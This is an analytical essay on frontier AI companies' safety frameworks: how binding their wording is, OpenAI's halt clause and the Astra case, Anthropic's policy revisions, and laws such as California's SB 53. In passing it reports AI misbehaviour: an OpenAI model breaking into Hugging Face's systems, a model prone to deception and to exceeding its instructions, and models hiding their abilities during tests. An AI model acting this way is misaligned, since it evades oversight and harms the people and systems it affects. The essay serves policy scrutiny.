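Emergency planners use "preparedness" for floods and epidemics, which they don't cause. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework deals with dangerous abilities in models that OpenAI builds, so the word makes the company sound less in control of the danger than it is. The title of Magic's AGI Readiness Policy has the same fault. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) But neither title is a promise that things will go well. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework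 is named after the result everybody wants, safety, and a reader can't tell from the title who will judge whether the company has achieved it.

xAI's Risk Management Framework has a soberer title, which admits that there are risks and doesn't claim to remove them. Campos wanted companies to borrow from risk management as other dangerous industries practise it, which involves stating how much risk is acceptable and showing that the actual risk is lower. By that standard xAI's title claims a good deal for a document that leaves its own procedures optional.

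"Governance" comes closest to describing who decides. Microsoft uses the word, and in May 2026 OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements. It did not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI says "remains the foundation" of its approach. The new framework's contents list includes responsibility for managing risk, advice from outside experts, external reporting of incidents, and how the document can be changed. The title describes these contents fairly well, but it would fit weak procedures equally well.

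METR's tally of twelve documents suggests that buyers and journalists can't rely on a title to tell whether a company has stated conditions for halting development. Four companies used "safety" in their titles, but two of them, Amazon and Naver, had stated no such conditions. Nvidia had stated some, in a document called a Frontier AI Risk Assessment. The sample is small, and the tally doesn't measure how strict the conditions are.

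In April 2026, Meta replaced its Frontier AI Framework with an *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a name that brings back "scaling" without "responsible". In the title, "scaling" seems to refer to building more powerful AI. But the post announcing the change, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), describes an approach to safety that "scales with the technology", so the word can refer to the models, the protections or both.

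*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) is about words that, like "scaling", have several senses. It argues that misleading AI terms can systematically benefit powerful actors while other people bear the risk. One of its examples is "bias", which can make discrimination sound like a technical glitch. Meta benefits from a word that investors can hear as growth and worried readers as stronger protection. That doesn't prove Meta chose it for this reason, since "scaling" is also common industry jargon.

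### The case against "frontier"

Critics have objected to "frontier", the most common word in the titles. Gina Helfrich argued in *The harms of terminology* (2024) that people should reject the term "frontier AI" because it does harm. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier made a related argument in *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024), an essay reproduced on Schneier on Security. They wrote that people in American history had used talk of frontiers to justify land grabs, imperialism and exploitation. In their view, applying the word to AI makes a lack of oversight seem natural, because a frontier is a place not yet governed by law.

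The word "frontier" also has a duller meaning. The blog Making Science Public (2023) cites the *Oxford English Dictionary*, which defines the adjective as "at the forefront or cutting edge" of research or technology. The blog also notes that an influential paper on regulating frontier AI linked the term to danger, rather than to opportunity as one might expect. The UK paper defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. Calling a company's technology "frontier" can therefore flatter it and also invite closer scrutiny of the company.

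The UK definition raises a more practical problem because "frontier" is relative. A model can drop out of the category when a rival releases a better one, without becoming any less dangerous. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts* finds the term very helpful for discussing the most advanced models but warns that governance shouldn't be limited to them. A framework could avoid the problem by covering any model above a fixed level of capability.

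### Do names change what people think of a policy?

Much of this criticism assumes that audiences get their impressions from names. Campos thought that "responsible scaling" was "heavily misleading policymakers" but cited no survey or experiment to show it. The UK paper is some evidence to the contrary, because the officials who adopted the phrase also listed preparations to pause among its requirements. They had evidently read more than the name, but legislators and voters have less time to do so.

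*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, maintains that terms, metaphors and definitions can strongly affect policy agendas and how well laws work. It notes that the 2023 UK summit was organized around "frontier AI models", while "general-purpose AI" became a central category in the EU's AI Act. This makes it plausible that names matter, but these are names for the technology, which can determine whom a law covers. The title of a company's policy has no such effect. Neither Campos nor the review tested whether people would trust Anthropic's policy less if it were called "Voluntary Safety Commitments".

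### Commitments, goals and living documents

Whether a framework calls something a "commitment" or a "goal" may matter more than the framework's title, because the noun determines what would count as failure. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. In February 2026 it published one for Claude Opus 4.6 and described this as consistent with its commitment. Had it skipped the report, critics could have said that it broke its word, rather than only that it missed a target, as they could have if it had called the reports a "goal".

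Anthropic does use "goal" for other work. In April 2026 it announced that it had met two goals from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published plan of safety work: launching a set of ambitious research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. "Goal" is an honest word for research that may not succeed, but a poor one for something the company can simply decide to do, such as publishing a document. In 2024 Anthropic made an even weaker statement about its planned ASL-3 safeguards, giving what it called "non-binding descriptions". Readers could learn from these what the company intended, but had no grounds for complaint if it built something else.

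A "recommendation" differs from all of these because it can be addressed to somebody else. A company that recommends a safeguard to the whole industry says what it thinks should happen, without necessarily committing to act first or alone. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and moved some of it from commitments to recommendations.

Even "prepared" has two senses. On its 2023 page, METR asks whether a developer is "prepared to pause", which most people would take to mean willing. The UK paper also uses the phrase "making preparations to pause", which a company could do by drawing up a plan it never intends to use.

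Anthropic calls its policy a "living document" and logs the changes publicly. The phrase is fair warning that the text will change, and some changes are useful. Version 3.1, for example, clarified that a threshold for AI research referred to doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. But the phrase covers deleted promises as well as clarified definitions, so readers can't tell from it whether a particular commitment will survive the next version.

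## How far does a framework's wording bind the company that wrote it?

A company can fill a safety framework with commitments and still leave itself free to do almost anything. How much freedom a clause leaves depends on who must act, what triggers the duty, how strong the verb is, what exceptions apply, who judges whether the company has complied, and who can amend the text. The verb is the easiest of these to notice, but any of the others can cancel it, as when "we will" follows "if we think it necessary".

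### Three clauses taken apart

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, contains a fairly firm clause. Anthropic says it "will" publish a Risk Report every three to six months, describing the dangers of its models, its safeguards, and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Because the reports are due on a schedule, nobody has to decide first that a model is dangerous. Anthropic can redact the public version to protect trade secrets, privacy or public safety, among other reasons, but it must disclose that each redaction exists.

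Anyone can check whether a report came out on time. About once a year, Anthropic must also commission an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of carrying out the policy) propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic has to publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so it can change the rules without advance warning.

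The clause guarantees only a document, though. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with a model. The annual review covers procedure, "not substantive outcomes". Anthropic could publish every report on time, describe a serious danger candidly, and still proceed. In one such case, where Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to a danger rivals have already created, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

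Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), if a model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the company is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A model reaches the threshold if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. Halting development could cost OpenAI far more than publishing a report costs Anthropic.

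But the rest of the clause is weaker. It doesn't specify who must stop the work, and it appears in a table column headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines". The Safety Advisory Group uses "holistic judgment" to assess whether a model has reached the threshold, and OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or a designee) makes the final decision. The halt ends once OpenAI has specified a suitable standard. The clause doesn't require the company to publish that standard or to persuade any outsider that it is high enough. Leadership also decides on amendments to the framework after the group makes a recommendation, although the board can reverse leadership's decisions.

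OpenAI had to apply this clause in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), posted on 7 August, said the company could not rule out that Astra, then an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements and let the rest continue. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, adds that the company had stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned run was still on hold, but smaller ones were going ahead.

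OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), it had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released Astra on 3 September, along with its *Safety overview* (2026).

Whether OpenAI met its framework's requirement to "halt further development" depends on how strictly the wording is read. On a strict reading, all work on Astra should have stopped as soon as the company suspected it had a Critical model, unless it already had a suitable standard. On a lenient reading, the duty to halt begins only when OpenAI decides that a model has reached the threshold, and it announced that decision only when it also considered its safeguards sufficient. A separate passage supports the lenient reading, since it calls for extra safeguards, but no halt, during the development of a model that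 OpenAI forecasts will reach the Critical level. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required OpenAI to "slow down" development, which is closer to what the company did than "halt" is.

Even so, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the model use it monitored. But the clause wasn't the only reason for the monitoring. The company was also responding to a recent incident in which another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

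OpenAI's clause on outside testing is discretionary. The company will work with third parties to evaluate a model's dangerous abilities "if we deem that a deployment warrants deeper testing", and then only "when available and feasible". The verb is again "will", but it has almost no effect because OpenAI decides both whether deeper testing is warranted and whether it is feasible. OpenAI could therefore release a model with no independent testing and still comply fully. The clause is not much stronger than xAI's statement that it "may utilize" its thresholds. OpenAI did plan for government agencies and selected AI safety organizations to test Astra.

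### Grading OpenAI's whole framework

OpenAI released the current version of its framework in April 2025, and its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), advertised "stronger requirements" for reducing risk. Five months later, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues graded the framework's provisions in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) and reached the conclusion stated in the title.

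Coggins and colleagues borrowed their method from research on how people use objects. In that field, an affordance is an action that an object makes possible for a particular person in particular circumstances. A football makes a game possible only if somebody finds it, knows how to play, and lives among other people who want to play. Coggins and colleagues treated the framework as an object in this sense and graded how strongly its provisions push OpenAI's leadership, the Safety Advisory Group, and the board's Safety and Security Committee towards or away from reducing risk.

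| Grade | Meaning | Example from OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Requires an action, with no way around it | None found |
| Refuse | Rules out an action, with no way around it | The Safety Advisory Group blocking a decision by leadership |
| Request | Calls for an action that people can avoid | Testing models for help with biological weapons |
| Encourage | Favours an action | Releasing models with "Medium" capabilities |
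| Discourage | Disfavours an action | Recommending extra safeguards for those models |
| Allow | Leaves an action open | Leadership making decisions without the group |

They checked which dangers the framework covers by comparing it with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from the research literature into 24 categories. The framework requests some evaluation in three categories, requests some research in three more, and only allows evaluation in the other 18. Even the three categories with requested evaluation are only partly covered. One of them includes weapons of every kind, but the framework has no tests for lethal autonomous weapons or high-yield explosives, and calls only for research on nuclear and radiological weapons.

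The figure of three out of 24 mostly reflects the framework's purpose, so it is less damning than it sounds. The repository's categories include environmental harm, unequal performance across groups, and the welfare of AI systems, but OpenAI wrote its framework for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI tests for many other problems elsewhere, such as bias, hallucination and deception.

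They make a better point about how a risk gets onto OpenAI's list. The company tracks a risk most closely only if it meets five criteria, including that it is measurable, that it wasn't possible with older tools, and that its harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy. A harm could kill thousands without meeting all five, since it might build up slowly or nobody might have devised a good test for it yet.

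The finding about "Medium" capabilities is the weakest. An earlier version of OpenAI's framework rated models as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI removed the lower two ratings in April 2025, explaining that they had played no part in how it operated. Coggins and colleagues take this as encouragement to release Medium models, and note that the company had already released one called o1. But removing a rating doesn't encourage a release, so "allow" would be a more natural grade. They also describe these models as having medium capabilities for severe harm, whereas OpenAI judged in April 2025 that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The company was assessing its own models, but the study includes no test results that contradict it.

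### The chief executive's power to override

The study's most important finding is that leadership makes the final decisions. It can overrule the Safety Advisory Group and can also skip it altogether, since under the framework the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, and controls the resources for carrying out the framework. One person could therefore choose the advisers, set their budget, and ignore their advice or never ask for it.

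The board sits above leadership. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require information, and the board can reverse a decision. Coggins and colleagues grade these powers as requests because nothing obliges the board to use them. They also doubt the committee's independence because the chief executive helped to lead it. Their evidence is an OpenAI announcement from May 2024, sixteen months before the study, so it is a poor guide to who led the committee by the time of the study. They make a stronger point when they recall that the board tried and failed to hold the chief executive to account in 2023.

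Somebody has to make the final decision, and letting an advisory group stall a release indefinitely would create other problems. At Anthropic, the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer likewise make the "ultimate determination" about a model. OpenAI's arrangement is weaker because it lets leadership proceed without hearing from the advisory group at all. The company could easily require written advice before every decision while leaving leadership free to reject it.

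### If a rival releases a dangerous system

Under OpenAI's framework, if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" that it requires. Before doing so, it must rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

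This exception could relax the document's other duties, including the halt clause, since it covers Critical systems. Some of its conditions are demanding. For example, OpenAI must make a public acknowledgement, which outsiders could easily check and the company would probably find embarrassing. The other conditions are less strict than they look. OpenAI assesses the overall risk itself, and any further contribution to that risk seems small once a rival has released a dangerous model. OpenAI must also be more protective than the rival, which is easy if the rival has almost no safeguards.

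Coggins and colleagues conclude that the clause makes OpenAI more tolerant of releasing dangerous systems and supports the prediction of a race to the bottom. OpenAI says it would keep its safeguards above the rival's level to avoid such a race. Both could be right, because the condition slows the weakening of safeguards without preventing it. If two companies had the same clause and each committed to keeping its safeguards slightly stronger than the other's, neither could fall below the other, and the clause would work well. But a third company with no framework could still lead both to weaken their safeguards.

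OpenAI may not even need the exception to take rivals into account. When its Safety Advisory Group assesses whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning models that other companies have released. The framework doesn't require specific public notice of this step. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but it can redact or summarize that reasoning. A rival's recklessness could therefore lead OpenAI to accept weaker safeguards, and outsiders might never learn how much the rival's conduct had influenced the decision. Anthropic's policy instead makes some of the company's promises to delay development depend on what rivals do.

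### Has OpenAI changed these provisions?

The override was still in place when the Future of Life Institute's reviewers objected to it in 2026.

The discovery that Astra might be a Critical model then made a revision urgent. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI said the rewrite was meant to bring safeguards together across training and release, and to take better account of future models. Those aims concern the safeguards themselves, so a rewrite could achieve them without changing the chief executive's powers. None of the four posts OpenAI published about Astra between 7 August and 3 September announces a change to the override or the competitor clause.

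The April 2025 text said that OpenAI would "expect" to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 1 September, the company announced that Astra had reached that level, repeating the April 2025 definition almost word for word, but it presented no revised framework with the announcement. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices. Because OpenAI had written "expect" and not "will", critics could complain that the update was late but not that the company had broken a commitment.

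### How much of the result follows from the method?

Coggins and colleagues argue that the framework demands nothing, partly because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". If that were enough, no voluntary framework could demand anything, however strictly a company worded it, and they could have reached this result without reading the clauses. A statute is also only text until somebody enforces it, yet they suggest using the same method on the EU's AI Act, whose duties they presumably would not all dismiss for that reason.

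Their own grades don't fit this argument either. They grade the "filibuster" sentence as "refuse" because they say it prevents the Safety Advisory Group from blocking leadership. "Refuse" is as strong as "demand" on their scale, since people can't work around either. So they think a PDF can absolutely forbid the advisory group from doing something but can't absolutely require anything of the company.

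The two cases differ in who can enforce the rule. Leadership can hold the group to its limits because it appoints the members, but inside OpenAI only the board can hold leadership to its own limits. This explanation leads to roughly the same worry about the chief executive, but it depends on how OpenAI distributes power rather than on the file format. It also means the same sentence could bind more tightly if a law such as California's backed it. The study lists among its limitations that it did not systematically examine how regulation affects the document.

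A larger gap is that the study's tables do not grade the framework's two best candidates for a "demand", which are the instruction to halt development at the Critical level and the promise not to release a High model until OpenAI has sufficiently reduced the risk. Coggins and colleagues could reasonably have graded both as requests, since leadership decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards suffice. But they needed to make that argument to show that the framework guarantees nothing.

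The study also looked at a single company's document, whereas *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assessed twelve companies, which at least made comparisons possible. The study reports no check on whether different readers would assign the same grades. To test the method, several people could separately grade a set of clauses with the company names removed, including Anthropic's Risk Report clause and a few lines of statute. If the graders agreed with one another and their grades differed between documents, the scale would be measuring something useful.

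The finding about the override holds despite all of these objections because it is based on sentences that OpenAI wrote. A reader who rejects affordance theory entirely can still confirm it in a few minutes.

### The case for leaving room for judgement

Companies argue that they leave so much open because the science of testing models is immature, and a strict rule written too early may turn out to be wrong. For example, Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, automatically required stronger safeguards if a model could survive and copy itself without human help. A year later, Anthropic decided that the level of ability it had specified did not call for those safeguards, and that reaching it would lead only to more testing and faster preparation.

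The 2023 policy also required a full round of tests every three months. According to Anthropic, this forced staff to focus on running tests often instead of improving them, and the company extended the interval to six months. It dropped a fixed safety margin between its models and the danger level because nobody could say with confidence how large the margin should be. It has also struggled to define the point at which AI has automated AI research. It revised that threshold in April 2026 and again in July, when it said the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize".

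OpenAI has had similar trouble. It used to check its safeguards by repeating its capability tests with the safeguards switched on, but it abandoned this approach in 2025 as "flawed". In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that it hoped to produce safety cases like those used in other safety-critical industries, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. It doubted that it could make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI ability brings new complexity.

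These are good reasons not to fix every test in advance. A precise rule that measures the wrong thing wastes effort and can create false confidence. But a threshold set early may be too lax or too strict, and a company under commercial pressure has more reason to notice when it is too strict. The three changes to Anthropic's 2023 rules described above all loosened a requirement. Anthropic also tightened some rules in the same period. For example, it added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state weapons programme.

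Companies also use the argument that the science is immature to justify more than it supports. It justifies changing the tests as researchers learn more, but it does not justify letting OpenAI's chief executive skip the advisory group, or letting OpenAI alone decide whether a model warrants outside testing. Rules about whom a company must consult, what it must publish and when do not depend on advances in testing. Anthropic tightened some of its own in April 2026 by allowing the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews of the company's Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, while keeping the tests flexible.

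A company can also write a rule for what to do when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI's framework has one for models that may be hiding their abilities during tests. If OpenAI can't get around the problem, it is to assume a "conservative upper bound" on what the model can do. The halt clause would be much firmer if it similarly took effect when OpenAI could not rule out that a model had reached the Critical level.

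Anthropic no longer sets out a fixed list of controls for future models. It now prefers to ask whether a developer can make a strong argument that its models are safe. It acknowledges that, under this more flexible standard, developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument. Its preferred solution is for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. Under its own policy, however, outside reviewers can criticize a Risk Report in public but cannot block a release.

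Discretion can also lead a company to be more careful. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to the model it had released that month, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The model had done badly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions to finish a task. Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026) credits the company for this but argues that a private company should not decide whether its own potentially dangerous product reaches the public. OpenAI had set the bar itself and could have judged that the model met it.

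## Which of a company's safety documents has legal force?

Until 2026, no American AI law penalized a company for breaking its own safety framework. California changed that with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a separate, less well-known framework to satisfy the law, and those are probably the documents California can enforce, rather than Anthropic's RSP or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

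Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before California's SB 53 took effect. It said the document would serve for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while the RSP would remain its voluntary policy. OpenAI's equivalent is the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which it names as both its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of a "Safety & Security Framework" for the European Union. OpenAI therefore seems to have at least three documents.

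Under SB 53, a company could use its voluntary framework as its legal one. There are legitimate reasons to keep the two separate. In version 3.0 of the RSP, Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for dangers such as existential threats, a much higher bar than the law's, and says it wants to keep the policy focused on the risks it considers most important. But having separate documents also lets a company leave its most impressive promises out of the one the state can enforce.

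### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires some AI developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risk. This and the law's other main duties apply to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon.

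The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing and the security of model weights. The law sets no minimum for any of them. A company could choose a very high threshold and modest safeguards and still have a valid framework, as long as it described them and did what it described.

The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't need anyone's approval for the change, and the law sets no standard for the justification.

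SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how the company manages it, and whether the company follows its framework. Good-faith statements are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. That exemption covers only statements, so a company that breaks its framework through an honest mistake has still broken the law.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, based on the revenue Mowshowitz reported. The fine alone would hardly deter a company of that size, though a public lawsuit over safety might.

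Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), objected that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance. Enforcement depends on press reports, tips from whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. The law helps the attorney general somewhat by forbidding companies to retaliate against staff responsible for managing safety risks who report a violation. It also requires companies to publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using models internally. The public can't see the summaries sent to the office, because the law exempts them from California's public records rules.

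### OpenAI's two frameworks side by side

| | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (named under SB 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
| Top cyber threshold | "Critical" | "Tier 3", in nearly the same words |
| Strongest duty | Halt development at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards | Withhold a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
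| Outside testing | OpenAI "will" arrange it if it judges the testing warranted and feasible | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |

OpenAI's legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, sets nearly the same thresholds as its voluntary Preparedness Framework. For example, the legal document's second tier for biological and chemical weapons repeats the Preparedness Framework's "High" threshold, including the comparison with tools available in 2021. The two documents differ in what OpenAI must do once a model reaches a threshold. The Frontier Governance Framework has no clause that halts development, so OpenAI makes that promise only in the Preparedness Framework.

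This mattered in August 2026, when OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra. If the company had continued, the attorney general would have struggled to show a breach of the framework that OpenAI had named under SB 53. That document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for more detail on "deployment governance" and describes OpenAI's practices as the two frameworks taken together, but this is a weak basis for enforcing a duty to stop development.

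The legal document is broader in other respects. It applies to smaller disasters and covers harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in an election. But OpenAI commits to little on manipulation, since it calls its approach "exploratory" and sets no tiers for it.

The voluntary documents also seem to get more attention than the compliance documents. OpenAI announced the Frontier Governance Framework in a post of a few short paragraphs, and when the company slowed work on Astra, Axios explained the decision by citing the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's compliance document got a same-day story, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), which noted that no other major AI company had yet published such a plan. But *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a detailed analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, mentions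 the compliance document only in a footnote. A count of news coverage would be better evidence than these few examples.

### What the law leaves out of Anthropic's promises

For Anthropic too, the less well-known document covers more kinds of risk. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 of the RSP no longer covers nuclear or radiological weapons and no longer mentions cyberattacks. The Frontier Compliance Framework covers all three.

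However, SB 53 doesn't require several of the RSP's most important promises, including the regular Risk Reports, the yearly outside review, and the promises, conditional on what rivals do, to delay development. Anthropic can break or delete such a promise without breaching the framework it has named under SB 53, unless that framework repeats the promise.

When Anthropic released the compliance document, it wrote that the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning transparency practices as models became more capable or competition intensified. Two months later it dropped the RSP's pause commitment, citing competition. This didn't contradict its earlier statement, because Anthropic dropped the commitment openly and a pause is not a transparency practice. But the decision shows how little SB 53 protects promises made outside the legal document.

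Anthropic may be able to depart from its voluntary RSP without breaking California law. But if it told the public that it was following the RSP when it knew it wasn't, it could be making a false statement about its management of catastrophic risk, which the law prohibits.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to SB 53. Like SB 53, the act requires large developers to publish a framework, comply with it, justify material changes, and avoid false statements about their compliance, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

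The California and New York laws differ on false statements. New York also bans false statements about the wider subject of catastrophic risk, but Davis Polk points out that the act provides no way to enforce that ban. A false claim about a purely voluntary framework might therefore bring a fine in California but not in New York.

New York has an advantage over California in working out the details. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the state's financial regulator as having broad power to make rules under the act and enforce it. That power could let the regulator set how specific a framework must be. California's SB 53 does not explicitly give any agency the power to do this.

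In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to fine them for breaches. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with those duties, which apply whether or not a company signs the Code.

The Code calls for more than a description of the company's approach. A sample framework that METR (2025) based mainly on the Code's safety chapter has a section on deciding whether a model's risks are acceptable. OpenAI accordingly promises to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what might make that judgement wrong. For its most capable models, it will also decide every six months whether to update its report to regulators. If it finds that it hasn't followed the Code, it must draw up a plan to correct this.

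### What counts as a violation?

SB 53 penalizes a company that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" but doesn't explain how to judge compliance with a vague clause. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Marta Ziosi and eleven others, includes the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces in implementing the law. The report favours the law's basic approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and the government verifies their claims. Under that approach, the government can verify less when a framework commits a company to little.

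Some commitments in OpenAI's legal document are easier to enforce than others. If the company skipped its yearly assessment of the framework, the attorney general could easily prove it. If it released a model without any outside testing, that would not breach the clause on outside experts, because OpenAI only "may" consult them. If it released a model that outsiders considered too dangerous, the attorney general would have to show that the risk exceeded "acceptable levels", which OpenAI assesses partly by "holistic judgment". The allegation about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex shows that disputes over wording already occur.

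The law also doesn't specify how to count violations. If a company ran a model without promised safeguards for 60 days, a court might find one violation or 60, making the maximum fine either $1 million or $60 million. The law doesn't address what happens if a company deletes a clause the day before acting in a way that would have violated it. As written, it would only require the company to publish the new version and a reason for the change within 30 days.

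Some serious events don't trigger the reporting duty in California's SB 53. In *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reported that the law did not cover the incident in which an OpenAI model broke into another company's systems. This may be because most of the statute's categories of "critical safety incident" require death, injury or a catastrophe, and the remaining one concerns models that deceive their own developer.

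### The White House accord

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed a set of them, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

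An outside auditor could supply some of the checking that SB 53 lacks. However, missing the accord's deadline would break a promise to the president, which might be unwise but wouldn't be illegal. Similarly, a new California law creates government-approved auditors, though nothing obliges an AI company to use one (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

### Does a duty to follow your own text make the text vaguer?

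SB 53 penalizes a company for breaking a promise in its framework but not for leaving the promise out, so a company's lawyers have good reason to change "will" to "may". A separate voluntary document might reduce this problem, since the company can still make ambitious promises there without risking a fine for breaking them. However, the public may assume that the ambitious document is the enforceable one.

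OpenAI's two documents partly fit this theory. The legal one omits the halt clause and has weaker wording on outside testing. But the thresholds didn't become vaguer, and a document written to explain compliance with several laws would naturally leave out promises that none of those laws requires. Anthropic loosened the RSP soon after SB 53 took effect, but the RSP isn't its legal document, and Anthropic gave competition as the reason.

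Frameworks were also vague before SB 53 could have had much effect, since the low scores in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* date from before the law took effect. A better test would have people grade frameworks from before and after that date without knowing which are which, and compare companies above $500 million in revenue with those below it. If the law encourages vagueness, the larger companies' frameworks should have become vaguer relative to the smaller companies'.

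Minimum standards would weaken the incentive to publish an empty framework, because a company could then be penalized for that as well as for breaking its commitments. California is considering some. In September 2026, according to Moses, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare recommendations on compulsory independent verification, auditors based inside AI companies, and emergency shutdowns. His office announced the next steps on 18 November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) called the proposals "sweeping", but no California law yet set a safety standard that a model had to meet before release.

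## Are safety commitments weakened quietly after they are announced?

A company that finds a safety commitment inconvenient can break it, or remove it from the published document before acting against it. Revising the document is usually legal and often sensible, but people who remember the original commitment may keep giving the company credit for it if nobody tells them it was removed.

A revision is quiet if it weakens a commitment and the company omits or plays down the change in its own announcement or change log. Critics who allege quiet revisions often show that a company weakened a commitment but not that it concealed the change. Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment in February 2026 was a large change but not a quiet one, because the company published a post explaining it.

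### OpenAI's tests of fine-tuned models

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework required safety tests of fine-tuned versions of its models. The version it published on 15 April 2025 dropped that requirement. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, noticed within a day. He wrote on X that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*).

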